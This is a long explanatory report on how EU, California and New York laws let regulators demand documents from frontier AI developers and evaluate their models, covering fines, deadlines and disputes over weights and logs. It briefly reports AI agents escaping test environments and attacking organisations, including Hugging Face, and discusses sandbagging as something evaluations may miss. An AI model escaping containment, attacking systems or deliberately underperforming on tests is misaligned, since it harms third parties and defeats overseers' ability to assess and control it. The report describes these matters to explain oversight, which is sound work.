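# Statutory information-gathering and inspection powers over frontier AI developers

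## What are information powers, and whom do they cover?

Information-gathering powers allow a public authority to require documents, answers, reports or access from a company, which faces a penalty if it refuses or misleads. Regulators of banks, medicines and aviation have held such powers for decades. More recently, legislators have extended them to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The European Union did this through its AI Act of 2024, California through the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53), and New York through the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act). State attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission can also investigate AI companies under older, general laws.

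Most of what a regulator would want to know about a new model is stored on its developer's computers: how much computing went into training, what the safety tests found, and what the model did when engineers connected it to the internet. Outsiders can at least test the model once it is on sale, but until then they depend on the developer's account. Developers do volunteer information, sometimes even when it is embarrassing. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

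Voluntary disclosure lets the company choose what to tell and when, but compulsory reporting has not satisfied regulators either. In November 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that her officials had received incident reports from the companies but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. They had therefore sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe, according to her remarks in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The AI Act already required those reports, so her complaint is mainly an argument for a right to ask follow-up questions. She added that the companies sometimes do not know what their agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) are doing. A legal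 demand cannot produce facts that nobody recorded, but it can make a company investigate.

California's legislators gave a different reason in the findings that open SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). They acknowledged that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but found that not all developers reported consistently enough to protect the public. New York's legislators repeated this almost word for word in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the final RAISE Act. Neither text names a developer that fell short, so the findings are better evidence of the legislators' motives than of inadequate reporting.

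Six bodies hold the powers that matter here:

- The EU AI Office supervises the most general AI models for the European Commission, and the European Commission's *Article 3* equates the two in law, so that a formal demand from the Office is a demand from the Commission.
- California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, receives the incident reports and confidential risk summaries that SB 53 requires.
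- California's attorney general, the state's chief law officer, is the only official who can sue for penalties under SB 53.
- A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS), which otherwise regulates banks and insurers, will receive filings under the RAISE Act and write rules for them.
- New York's attorney general can sue developers that break the RAISE Act.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US agency for consumer protection and competition, and it can investigate most companies for unfair or deceptive practices.

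### Six kinds of power

Filing duties and incident reporting require the developer to provide information without waiting for a request. Under a filing duty, it must publish or send specified documents on a schedule, or when it takes a specified step such as releasing a model. Both state laws require large developers to publish a frontier AI framework, which explains how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk. New York also requires a disclosure statement covering the developer's owners, offices and contact persons, renewed at least every two years. If a developer skips a required document, California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, and New York's can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a missing or false disclosure statement, the New York office can itself impose a penalty of $1,000 a day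 after a hearing.

Developers must file incident reports after particular events rather than on a schedule. California gives a developer 15 days to report after discovering a "critical safety incident", a category that includes loss of control over a model that results in injury. New York gives 72 hours, starting when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that such an incident has happened. Both laws require the developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A large developer that fails to report faces the same lawsuits as it would for a missing document. The weakness in these rules is that the developer decides, at least at first, whether an event fits the definition, and a regulator cannot dispute that decision if it never hears of the event.

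Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand the documentation that the Act requires model providers to keep, plus anything else it needs to assess whether they comply. Its request must state the legal basis, the purpose, the information wanted, the deadline and the possible fines (European Commission, *Article 91*). The AI Office sent its first such letters on 24 August 2026 under the heading "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (GPAI is short for general-purpose AI). The Commission can send a request before accusing a provider of any breach. When Bloomberg reported in December 2026 that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, a spokesperson replied that it had so far "only sent requests for information".

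A provider that ignores a request, or answers it misleadingly, risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Article 101* lets the European Commission impose this fine itself, after hearing the provider, and lets the EU's Court of Justice cancel, reduce or increase it. For a company with a turnover of $2 billion, the maximum is $60 million, sixty times what California could seek for a single violation. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted when it sets the amount.

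Investigative subpoenas, which some statutes call civil investigative demands, are used mainly in the United States. An attorney general or the FTC issues one before any lawsuit, usually to find out whether a company has broken a general law such as a ban on deceiving consumers. If the company refuses, the agency generally has to ask a court to order compliance, which is the main difference from an EU request. The company faces punishment for contempt if it defies the order. A judge therefore usually considers the company's objections before it pays any penalty.

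Evaluation access lets the regulator examine the model itself, whereas an information request yields only the developer's description of it. *Article 92* allows the European Commission to open an evaluation if the documents it has gathered are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate risks that could spread across the Union. It can test the model with its own staff or appoint independent experts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to ask for source code, model weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's behaviour) and the same access that the developer's employees have. The maximum fine for refusing is the same as for refusing an information request.

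Finally, on-site inspection gives officials access to the developer's premises or systems, where they can examine records and question people without waiting for the company to choose what to send. The authority initiates the inspection, sometimes without warning. The consequences of refusal depend on the statute. In EU competition cases, a company that refuses to admit inspectors risks a fine of up to 1 percent of its turnover, while a US workplace safety inspector who is refused entry can ask a judge for a warrant.

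Information powers let authorities find things out, and other powers let them act on what they learn. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes requests and evaluations as the lower steps of a sequence that ends with an order to fix, restrict or withdraw a model, which is a remedy rather than an information power.

### Whom the laws cover

The state laws use the term "frontier developer", while the AI Act applies to the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model. A provider is roughly a company that develops a model able to do a wide range of tasks and places it on the market (makes it available in the Union for the first time). Any such provider can receive an information request, but the heavier duties and the risk-based ground for an evaluation apply only to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk.

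A model enters that class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since capability is hard to measure, the European Commission's *Article 51* adds a presumption that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A provider can contest the presumption by showing from the model's actual capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold.

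California and New York set their threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and count the computing used for later fine-tuning and other changes to the model. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold. It becomes a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in combined gross revenue in the previous calendar year. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York originally used a compute-based test for this category too, but adopted California's revenue test in its final amendment. The RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, whereas California's SB 53 has no such express limit, according to the same comparison.

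A well-funded start-up that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations but sold almost nothing would have to report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about any model it released. Because of the revenue threshold, it would not need a frontier AI framework. In both states, the penalty clauses for missed reports also name only large frontier developers. A model trained with 5×10^25 operations is presumptively in the EU's top class but falls outside both state laws.

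A compute threshold is useful because a company can work out before training whether it will cross it, but the threshold becomes outdated. Under recital 111 of the AI Act, reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, it should change as algorithms and hardware become more efficient. The Commission can make that change itself by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. As part of its review, it must consider whether people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered. This is difficult at present because the developer holds the information on how much computing was used.

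The laws have come into force in stages. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* dates the duties of model providers from August 2025 and enforcement from August 2026. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* confirms that the article on fines for those providers did not apply during that first year. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, postponed the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), expanded the AI Office's enforcement role. It did not change the dates for model providers. The remaining dates below come from the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) and Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

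| Law | What starts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | The act as a whole | 1 January 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Information requests, evaluations and fines | 2 August 2026 |
| EU Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 | Detailed rules for evaluations and fine proceedings | 10 August 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The act as a whole | 1 January 2027 |
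| EU AI Act | Duties for models on the market before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |

### Three states of a model

A law may cover a company without covering all of its models at all times. A model can be in training or testing, while its developer is still building it and measuring what it can do. It can be in internal use, when the developer's staff and their agents rely on it for real work such as writing code or running experiments. Or it can be released, when someone outside the company can use it through a product, a download or a connection to the developer's servers. Internal use often continues after release, and it can also continue indefinitely if the model is never released.

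Testing and internal use are hard to separate in practice. An engineer who asks an unfinished model to repair the code that trains it is arguably doing both. The state laws treat internal use as a separate step, requiring a framework to cover the decision to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally", but they do not define "extensively". The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and a recital reprinted by the Future of Life Institute limits this exclusion to models with that "sole purpose".

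A model can do harm in any of these states. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test. According to ECO, two OpenAI models in that test generated more than 700 agents that took part in the break-in. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers were disputing how far the AI Act reaches while the AI Office questioned the two companies.

### The example model

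A hypothetical case lets us test each power against the same facts. A US company with $2 billion in revenue last year sells several AI models in Europe. It has trained another model using 3×10^26 operations. Its staff and their agents have used this model in their daily work for six months, but the company has never released it externally.

The model's training compute is thirty times the EU threshold and three times the state one, and the company earns four times the revenue that makes a frontier developer large, so size is not in dispute. The company is already a provider under the AI Act for the other models it sells in Europe. After six months of daily work, the new model is also hard to describe as merely a prototype being tested. The legal effect of keeping it inside the company remains open.

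## What documents can the EU AI Office demand?

An Article 91 request can cover the documents that a model provider must keep and further questions. In the European Commission's consolidated text, the word "necessary" applies only to the further questions. On that wording, officials can request a model's technical documentation simply to check it, but they must connect a question about, for example, the size of a company's security team to a duty in the Act.

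What the AI Office can ask for depends on which duties its requests may cover. Mondaq's account of the AI Office's first requests ties them to Articles 53 and 55, which contain the main duties of model providers. Article 91 itself refers to compliance "with this Regulation", meaning the whole Act. It therefore also covers Article 52, under which a provider must notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk. If the AI Office suspected that a company had failed to give this notice, it could ask how much computing power the training had used, even if it had no concerns under Articles 53 and 55.

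The company in the example can receive a request because it sells other models in Europe. The AI Office could plausibly call information about the unreleased model necessary if the company had used that model to build or test one it sells. Otherwise, the demand would depend on whether the Act can apply to a model used only internally.

### From dialogue to answer

The AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider before it sends a formal request. Article 91 sets no agenda or duration for the dialogue. Officials had been talking to providers for a year before they gained the power to compel answers. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, these "technical compliance dialogues" remain the AI Office's "first tool of choice", and the Office may turn to its formal powers where they are not sufficient.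 Talking first helps officials learn which records exist, but Article 101 appears to attach its fine for misleading information to a formal request, so a vague answer in the dialogue probably carries no fine.

A formal request must state its purpose, so the provider can check whether each question is necessary. The request must also set a deadline, but the Act does not fix a number of days. Under the European Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026, officials must consider the provider's interests and the need for a speedy investigation when they set the deadline. They can extend it if the provider gives good reasons before it expires and the delay would not harm the investigation.

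The provider normally replies electronically, with a qualified electronic signature, which EU law treats as equal to a handwritten one. A file that does not open, contains malware or has an unverifiable signature counts as never received, although the Commission must give the sender a reasonable time to fix the problem. The same regulation provides for real-time information sharing through a direct connection between computer systems, with the Commission deciding the method and duration. This suggests that some providers may have to supply continuing feeds of data as well as files.

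Article 91 requires the provider or its representative to supply the information requested. If the provider is a company, this duty falls to the people authorised by law or by the company's statutes to represent it. Lawyers can reply on the company's behalf, but it remains fully responsible if the answer is incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The European Commission explains that the rules apply to providers that place models on the Union market, wherever those providers are based. A provider from outside the Union must appoint an authorised representative inside it, so the AI Office can address a demand to a US developer's representative in Europe. Article 91 does not empower the AI Office to question the cloud company that hosts a model, the outside firm that tested it or an individual engineer.

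### Who can prompt a request

The Commission can send a request on its own initiative, but others can also ask it to send one, including the scientific panel, 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) reported in June that the Commission had appointed the panel, whose members serve two-year terms.

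The panel cannot issue a binding demand to a company, but if it lacks information it can send the Commission a substantiated request, and the Commission may then use Article 91 on its behalf. Access must be "necessary and proportionate" for the panel's tasks, which, according to the European Commission, include advising on how to classify and evaluate models. The panel could therefore seek a company's test results to improve an evaluation method, even if nobody doubted the company's compliance. Article 91 cites Article 68(2) for these tasks, apparently by mistake, since the implementing regulation treats that paragraph as the source of the experts' independence requirement. A provider's lawyers may well point this out, but it is unlikely to defeat a request.

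The panel can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning about a particular model. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel needs reason to suspect that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or that it meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. An alert about classification could expose a model whose provider had failed to notify the Commission. The panel must name a contact point at the provider, describe the facts and give its reasons, and it can include information it gathered itself.

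After an alert, the Commission must inform the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states, before it uses its powers to assess the matter. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163* records that legislators expected alerts to trigger follow-ups such as investigations, but Article 90 does not require the Commission to act. The Commission can also request information without an alert. An alert is useful in practice because it puts the experts' warning on record and, as Christoph notes, can lead to an evaluation of the model.

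National authorities can also prompt a request. Only the Commission can enforce the rules for model providers, but *Article 88, EU AI Act* allows national market surveillance authorities, which supervise AI products, to ask it to use its powers when they need help. If one of these authorities cannot finish investigating a high-risk AI system because it cannot obtain information about the underlying model, *Article 75* requires the AI Office to send it, within 30 days, any information the Office considers relevant. Companies that build products on someone else's model can also complain to the AI Office, and Mondaq suggests that such complaints may become an increasingly important basis for requests.

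### The documents that exist

The AI Office receives some of the relevant documents without requesting them. The table combines the duties in Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) with the European Commission's list of documents providers should submit.

| Document | Who should have it | How the AI Office gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 53) | All providers, except for open-source models without systemic risk | On request |
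| Information for companies that build on the model (Article 53) | All providers, with the same exception | On request |
| Copyright policy (Article 53) | All providers | On request |
| Summary of training content (Article 53) | All providers | The provider publishes it |
| Notification of a model with systemic risk (Article 52) | Providers of such models | The provider sends it |
| Records of adversarial testing (Article 55) | Providers of models with systemic risk | On request |
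| Serious incident reports (Article 55) | Providers of models with systemic risk | The provider sends them |
| Safety and Security Framework and Model Reports (Code of Practice) | Signatories with such models | The signatory sends them |
| Explanation of other means of compliance | Providers that have not signed the Code | The AI Office expects the provider to send it |

Technical documentation is the most basic document the AI Office can demand. Article 53, as reprinted in *EU AI Act*, requires providers to keep it up to date so that they can hand it over when the AI Office asks. Annex XI sets the minimum contents, which include how the company trained the model, what data it used and how much computing the training took. A company that has nothing to send because it never wrote the documentation has already broken Article 53.

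Article 55 is more useful to an official who wants to know whether a model is dangerous. Under the *EU AI Act*, the provider of a model with systemic risk must conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. It must also document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay", a looser standard than New York's 72 hours. The clause on risk assessment requires the provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use, but does not expressly require a written record. The AI Office can still ask how the provider reached its conclusions, but may find that no single document contains them.

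### What the Code of Practice adds

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills much of that gap for the companies that signed it. The European Commission describes the Code's three chapters as ways for providers to show that they comply with the Act. The transparency and copyright chapters cover the Article 53 duties of all model providers, while the safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few whose models pose systemic risk.

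Signatories to the safety chapter promise to send the AI Office two kinds of document. The Safety and Security Framework explains how the company assesses and manages systemic risks in general, much like the frontier AI framework in the US state laws. A Model Report applies that approach to a particular model. Because signatories send these documents without being asked, the AI Office can use Article 91 to request the evidence behind them, such as the test results that support a claim in a Model Report. If a signatory failed to send its framework, the AI Office could probably demand it as documentation drawn up under Article 55, since the framework is how the company has chosen to comply with that article.

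The Digital Omnibus also made the Commission responsible for checking the Code itself. Under Article 56(6), as amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Commission must assess whether codes of practice cover the duties in Articles 53 and 55, monitor whether they achieve their objectives, and publish its assessment of their adequacy.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the Code's signatories. In May 2026, Christoph described Meta as the most prominent model provider outside it. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act. For models with systemic risk, Article 55, as reprinted by activeMind.legal, requires the company to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" unless it follows a European harmonised standard. The European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests a gap analysis, in which the company compares its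 measures with those in the Code.

Providers that have not signed the Code of Practice can expect more requests for information and for access to their models. The Commission says the AI Office will understand less about how these providers comply, so it will typically need more detail, including about changes to a model throughout its life. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* cites this closer scrutiny as a reason to treat the Code as central even though it is voluntary.

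Article 91, however, does not distinguish between signatories and non-signatories. The different treatment comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which state that they are not legally binding. The AI Office can still question a signatory as closely as anyone else. It sent its follow-up questions about incidents, for example, to two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic.

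### Fines for refusing or misleading

A provider that intentionally or negligently ignores a request, or answers it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly, can be fined up to 3 percent of its turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million. The same maximum applies to breaches of the safety duties. The European Commission's consolidated text of Article 101 has no lower tier for withholding information. Christoph gives a lower tier of 1 percent or €7.5 million, and some press reports mention 7 percent, but both figures come from Article 99, which covers different conduct. Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement* lists Article 99's 7 percent tier for prohibited AI practices and its 1 percent tier for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

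Failure to answer is a separate ground for a fine, so a company can be fined even if its model turns out to meet every safety requirement. When the Commission sets the amount, it must take account of any commitments the provider made under a code of practice, but Article 101 does not specify whether these should raise or lower the fine. A company might receive a lower fine for signing the Code, or a higher one for breaking a commitment in it.

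Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, excluding annexes. It generally has five years from the conduct in question to adopt its decision. Under the implementing regulation, an information request or an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts this period, up to an overall limit of ten years, which court proceedings can extend. A company therefore gains little by delaying its answers in the hope that the case will expire.

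### Models already on the market

Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that they placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. Models placed on the market from that date onward must comply from the start. The date of training does not affect the deadline. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) identifies Article 111(3) as the source of the extra time. The Digital Omnibus amended other parts of Article 111 but left that paragraph unchanged.

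PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* describes the rule as postponing the AI Office's enforcement powers over older models until August 2027. This is broadly right, because the Commission can hardly assess compliance with duties that do not yet apply. But Article 91 contains no exception for older models. If a company built a new model by further training an old one, the AI Office could argue that it needs the old model's records to assess the new one. The rule does not help the developer of the example model, because it never placed that model on the market.

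### Requests about AI systems

According to the European Commission, the AI Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which adds components such as a user interface. A chatbot is a system, and the model that generates its replies is one part of it. The Digital Omnibus rewrote Article 75 to give the AI Office exclusive supervision of most systems whose developer also made the underlying model or belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. It did the same for systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise several categories, including systems for critical infrastructure and systems that police forces provide.

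For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can issue either a simple request or a binding decision. *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office* (ai-act-law.eu) contains the rules for both, and Articles 75c and 99 set the penalties. The maximum fines in the table are those for a large company, which faces the higher of the two amounts.

| | Request to a model provider (Article 91) | Simple request about a system (Article 75a) | Decision about a system (Article 75a) |
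|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company answer? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine for a misleading answer | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 1% of turnover or €7.5 million | 1% of turnover or €7.5 million |
| Maximum fine for no answer | 3% of turnover or €15 million | None | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Daily penalty until the company answers | No stated rate | None | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |

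Requests for information under Article 91 are always mandatory. Under its fifth paragraph, the company "shall supply the information requested". The AI Office headed its first letters to model providers "Simple request for information", which could be confused with the voluntary procedure for systems.

The AI Office has stronger means of forcing an answer about a system than about a model. For the company in the example, with $2 billion in annual turnover, the daily penalty could reach about $270,000. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments when it explains how to set an amount, but it does not say when they apply or set a rate, so it is doubtful whether the Commission could use them against a model provider. Article 75a also lets the AI Office inspect premises and order a company to retain data and documents that the Office may need later. Article 91 gives no power to order retention,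 although a provider that destroyed records it had a duty to keep would still risk a fine.

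## How does an EU evaluation of a model work?

Under Article 92, the AI Office can test any general-purpose model to check whether its provider is complying with the rules, but only if an information request has not produced enough information to decide. The Office can also test a model with systemic risk to investigate risks at Union level, and for this it needs neither an earlier request nor a suspicion that the provider has broken a rule.

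The Act does not define when information is "insufficient". Even complete and truthful answers could probably justify an evaluation, because they might still leave officials unable to tell whether a safeguard works. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, argued that access to a model should be a last resort. That fits an evaluation of compliance, where the Office has to request documents first, but Article 92 has no such condition for investigating systemic risk. Its leading example of a trigger is a qualified alert from the scientific panel, but the Office can act without one.

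### From consultation to access

The AI Office must consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board before it evaluates a model, but the Board has no veto. The Office may then hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal testing, its safeguards and its other procedures for reducing systemic risks. BSA (2026), which represents business software companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, wanted this dialogue to be compulsory because it might make more intrusive access unnecessary. The Commission left it optional, as it is in the Act.

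If the Office still needs the model, the Commission adopts a decision requesting access. Under Article 92, the request must state its reasons and contain much the same details as an information request. Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which the Commission adopted on 20 July 2026, also requires the decision to specify the technical means and conditions of access. The decision can also set minimum standards for how fast the model responds and how many queries it can handle. Testers may need to run thousands of attempts, which a provider could make impractical by slowing the connection.

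According to the European Commission's final text, access may include:

- an application programming interface (API), through which outside software sends the model queries and receives its answers;
- internal access, which the regulation does not define;
- the source code;
- the model weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and modify the system state (roughly, the data that the system holds while it works) during interaction with the model;
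- every level of access that the provider's employees have.

The Commission can ask for more access than employees have, since the regulation describes the access as "not limited to" theirs. That wording helps with an objection to the draft from the business association AI & Partners, which said that employee access differs from company to company, according to PPC Land (2026). A regulator restricted to employee access would see least at the companies that give their own staff the least access.

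Article 92 gives officials no right to enter the provider's premises, so they would normally work remotely, or on site if the provider agrees. Whether they can demand access to a model the provider has never released is disputed.

### The dispute over weights and logs

The Commission published a draft of the regulation on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. Industry objected most strongly to the access list. BSA argued that anyone who holds a model's weights can retrain it for other purposes, and that criminals and hostile states would try to steal them. It cited a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND that listed 38 ways of attacking weights. BSA proposed that the Commission test models through a monitored API or in a secure environment, so that the weights stay with the developer.

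Uuk (2026) supported the list in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. He argued that tests through an API can miss sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. His example was METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, warned that its set-up was not robust to sandbagging, and Uuk concluded that the testers could not have detected it without seeing the model's internal reasoning. This is good evidence that testers need more than ordinary API access, but it supports access to the model's reasoning more directly than a transfer of its weights.

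The final regulation still lists weights, but any access the Commission requests must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". The Commission would therefore need a reason to ask for weights if it could run the same tests remotely. Each decision sets its own conditions, so the Commission could also adopt BSA's secure environment in a particular case.

Uuk also asked for access to versions of a model without its safety measures, since a model that refuses dangerous requests may still have dangerous abilities. The final text does not mention such versions, but it requires providers to remove constraints that would "materially impede" an appropriate evaluation. The Commission could argue that a filter blocking the test questions is such a constraint.

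BSA's objection about infrastructure remains unresolved. Many providers run their models on another company's cloud servers, and once a provider publishes a model's weights, thousands of other organisations may host it. The provider may have no legal right to let officials into those systems. BSA suggested limiting the duty to infrastructure the provider owns or controls and creating a separate procedure for approaching hosting companies, but the Commission adopted neither idea.

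The Commission can also require a provider to disable logs that could record officials' access to the model. Uuk supported this because a provider that watched the tests could adjust the model's behaviour to suit them. CCIA Europe replied that the Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to maintain adequate cybersecurity, and that they need logs to do so. BSA added that without logs, a company could not check whether officials had used its code or weights only for the evaluation. It proposed a logging protocol that both sides would agree in advance.

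Both sides have a point, and the answer depends on which logs the Commission orders switched off. To protect its weights, a provider needs to know who has connected to its servers, but it does not need to read the testers' questions. The draft would have let the Commission order companies to "disable and remove" logging measures, but the final version only lets it order them to disable the measures. Both versions limit this power to what is necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation, which should let a company keep basic security records in most cases.

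### Choosing the experts

When the Commission appoints independent experts to run the tests, it normally finds them through a public call for expressions of interest, and it can keep a list to choose from later. It can also hire experts under the EU's general financial rules or appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

CCIA Europe objected to using panel members as evaluators because the panel also issues the alerts that can lead to an evaluation. An expert might then test a model that he or she had already described as dangerous. The objection has some merit on fairness grounds, but Article 92 expressly allows the Commission to choose evaluators from the panel. The Commission says most panel members work in academia, and it publishes their declarations of interest.

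The Commission must judge an expert's independence by considering any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with an AI provider. It must also consider the expert's contracts with the provider under evaluation, or any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months, though a recent contract does not automatically exclude an expert. Earlier evaluations for the Commission are also a factor, which partly addresses CCIA Europe's concern that one expert might learn the secrets of several competitors. Experts must declare their interests, keep what they learn confidential and maintain appropriate security.

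A provider can submit reasoned observations if it doubts an expert's independence or competence. To have the appointment ended on that basis, it must "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria. Even then, the Commission does not have to end the appointment.

Uuk considered the independence rules weaker than those of the European Medicines Agency, which restricts experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. Yet he recommended that, until August 2028, the Commission accept people who had just left an AI company, provided they had no current ties. He wanted stricter rules after that date because more qualified people should be available by then. He also proposed that experts wait 12 months after an evaluation before working for a provider, so that they could not write a favourable report in the hope of a job.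 The final regulation contains no such waiting period.

These experts are different from the external evaluators whom companies engage under the Code of Practice. The European Commission says the AI Office is separately developing qualification requirements for those evaluators.

### What can follow an evaluation

Neither the Act nor the regulation prescribes the tests, their duration or the form of the results. Uuk asked for longer evaluations of more complex and risky models, but the final text lets the Commission decide when it has enough information. The Commission's conclusions matter mainly for deciding whether to request measures from the provider under Article 93.

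The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the Union. The Commission can ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, and the article does not require an evaluation first. A provider that ignores a request can be fined.

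The provider of a model with systemic risk can avoid a dispute by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission can make these commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their conduct. The Commission resolves the matter faster this way but gives up a formal ruling on whether the provider broke the law.

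In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings or completes an evaluation. It can, for example, prevent a provider from making a model available on the market. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the Commission must find a breach of the Act on first examination. It therefore cannot use this power against a dangerous model if the provider appears to have followed every rule.

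Interim measures may be the part of the regulation most open to legal challenge. CCIA Europe argued that EU law provides for such measures only against AI systems, and that an implementing regulation cannot add powers to the law it implements. The argument is serious because the regulation rests on two provisions of the Act on the arrangements for evaluations and fine proceedings. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model, although that article contains no urgent procedure. CCIA Europe also wanted providers to have a right to be heard before the Commission imposes interim measures, which the regulation does not expressly grant.

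Uuk supported interim measures but wanted them to remain available after proceedings had opened. The final text still refers only to the period before proceedings open. After that, the Commission would have to rely on Article 93 to restrict the model.

If the Commission intends to impose a fine, it opens proceedings and sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to reply, and the Commission can ignore anything that arrives after the deadline. The provider has the right to ask to see the Commission's file only after the findings arrive. It receives the documents mentioned in the findings with business secrets removed. Only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom it has named in advance can see unredacted documents, and they must not share the contents with the company. A developer might therefore have to rely on hired specialists to check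 test results that its own engineers cannot see in full. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold documents from these specialists too, and neither they nor the provider can see the internal papers of the Commission or the scientific panel.

A request for access to a model restarts the five-year period for imposing a fine, as an information request does. For a continuing breach, the period begins when the breach ends. After a fining decision becomes final, the Commission has another five years to enforce it.

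The consultation changed several of these procedural rules. The table compares the draft with the final text on points where companies or campaigners asked for changes.

| Point | Draft, March 2026 | What critics wanted | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least four weeks, or up to two months in complex cases (CCIA Europe) | At least 21 days |
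| Length of the answer | 50 pages | Exceptions where justified (CCIA Europe) | 50 pages, with no stated exception |
| Form of the hearing | Written | An oral hearing and an independent hearing officer (BSA) | Written |
| Objections to an expert | No procedure | A formal right to object (CCIA Europe) | Reasoned observations |
| Experts' declarations of interest | Not required | Public declarations covering three years (Uuk) | Required |
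| Reopening a closed case | "At any time" | Only for significant new evidence (CCIA Europe) | Still possible, but without the words "at any time" |
| Publishing the results | No rule | A summary without trade secrets (Uuk) | No rule |

Industry gained more time and a way to challenge experts, but the Commission kept nearly all the access it had proposed. No rule requires the Commission to publish results, so the public might never learn what an evaluation found.

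### A hypothetical evaluation

By December 2026 the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic only information requests, so this section uses an invented case to show how the steps fit together. Suppose the company in the running example also sells a coding model in Europe, which it trained with 10^26 operations and released in late 2026. Security researchers report that criminals have used the model to break into hospital networks.

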